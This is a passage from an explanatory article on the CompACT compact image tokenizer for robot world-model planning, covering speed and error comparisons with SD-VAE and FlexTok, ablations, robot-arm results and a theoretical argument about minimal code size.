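| FlexTok | 16 | 1.625 | 1.503 | 14.48 |
| CompACT | 16 | 1.330 | 1.358 | 5.78 |
| CompACT | 8 | 1.373 | 1.391 | **4.83** |

Planning with CompACT's 8 tokens was 37 times as fast as with SD-VAE's 784. Kim and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, which is reasonable for RECON, where replacing SD-VAE with CompACT raised the error by 5% with 16 tokens and 9% with 8. But on SCAND, the increases were 28% and 31%. CompACT was more accurate than FlexTok, even with a quarter or an eighth as many tokens.

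Using fewer tokens explains only part of the speedup. SD-VAE's tokens are continuous, and its world model refines each prediction over many steps, while CompACT's model fills in discrete tokens in 4 or 8 steps. For FlexTok, which also uses discrete tokens, going from 64 tokens to 16 reduced the time by only about two seconds. CompACT spends most of its remaining time generating images to compare with the goal. When the planner compared tokens directly, the time for 16 tokens fell to 2.15 seconds, and the error on RECON rose slightly, from 1.330 to 1.379.

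Other design choices affected accuracy more than the number of tokens did. With 16 tokens, letting the DINOv3 features change during the encoder's training raised the error on RECON to 1.472. Training the world model without hiding part of the recent history raised it to 1.480. Both increases are about twice as large as the one from replacing SD-VAE with CompACT. The saved computation can also be used to run a larger model. A version with about three times as many parameters reduced the error to 1.305 and took 24.7 seconds, a seventh of SD-VAE's time.

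### Fewer tokens for robot arms

Fewer tokens sometimes gave better results on recordings of robot arms. Kim and colleagues trained a network to infer a robot's movement from two consecutive images. It explained 71.6% of the variation with 16 CompACT tokens per image, and 68.4% with an encoder that used 256 tokens. When a world model generated videos from a given series of actions, the robot's movements also matched the actions much more closely with CompACT, with an error of 0.112 compared with 0.338 for the 256-token encoder.

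The researchers suggest that each compact token tends to cover a meaningful part of the scene, such as the robot's gripper, which makes the effect of an action easier to predict. However, they trained CompACT further on the robot recordings and used the 256-token encoder as it was. CompACT also used DINOv3's features. The comparison therefore does not show that having fewer tokens caused the improvement.

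In a small test with a simulated arm that had to lift an object, the agent succeeded in 56% of attempts with either encoder. It needed fewer steps with CompACT, averaging 55.1 compared with 66.8.

### How many bits a planner needs

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for small codes. If every observation o has exactly one best action a\*, the smallest code that still lets an ideal planner choose correctly has an entropy of

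H(z) = I(o; a\*) = H(a\*)

The smallest sufficient code is just large enough to specify the best action, because any sufficient code must carry all the information about that action, and a code that stores only the action carries nothing more. A robot's actions involve only three to five numbers, so the researchers expect 128 bits to be far more than enough.

This is the same minimum as for the π\*-sufficient codes of Rakelly and colleagues, and it is too low for an agent that plans with a model, because a model that receives only the best action cannot predict what any other action would do. The best action also depends on the goal, which CompACT's encoder is not given when it compresses an image. The tokens have to support predictions for many possible goals, so the entropy of one action does not determine how many tokens are enough. The argument also assumes a known distribution of observations,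 so it gives no reason to expect better results on unfamiliar ones.

The experiments do not test this either. The navigation experiments used the standard split of the recordings into training and test sets. The world model was trained on journeys from RECON, SCAND and a third collection, and its planning was tested on other journeys from RECON and SCAND. The navigation images were in one sense unfamiliar to CompACT's encoder, which had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and was not trained further on the recordings. The researchers retrained the encoder for the robot arms because they considered those images too different from ImageNet.
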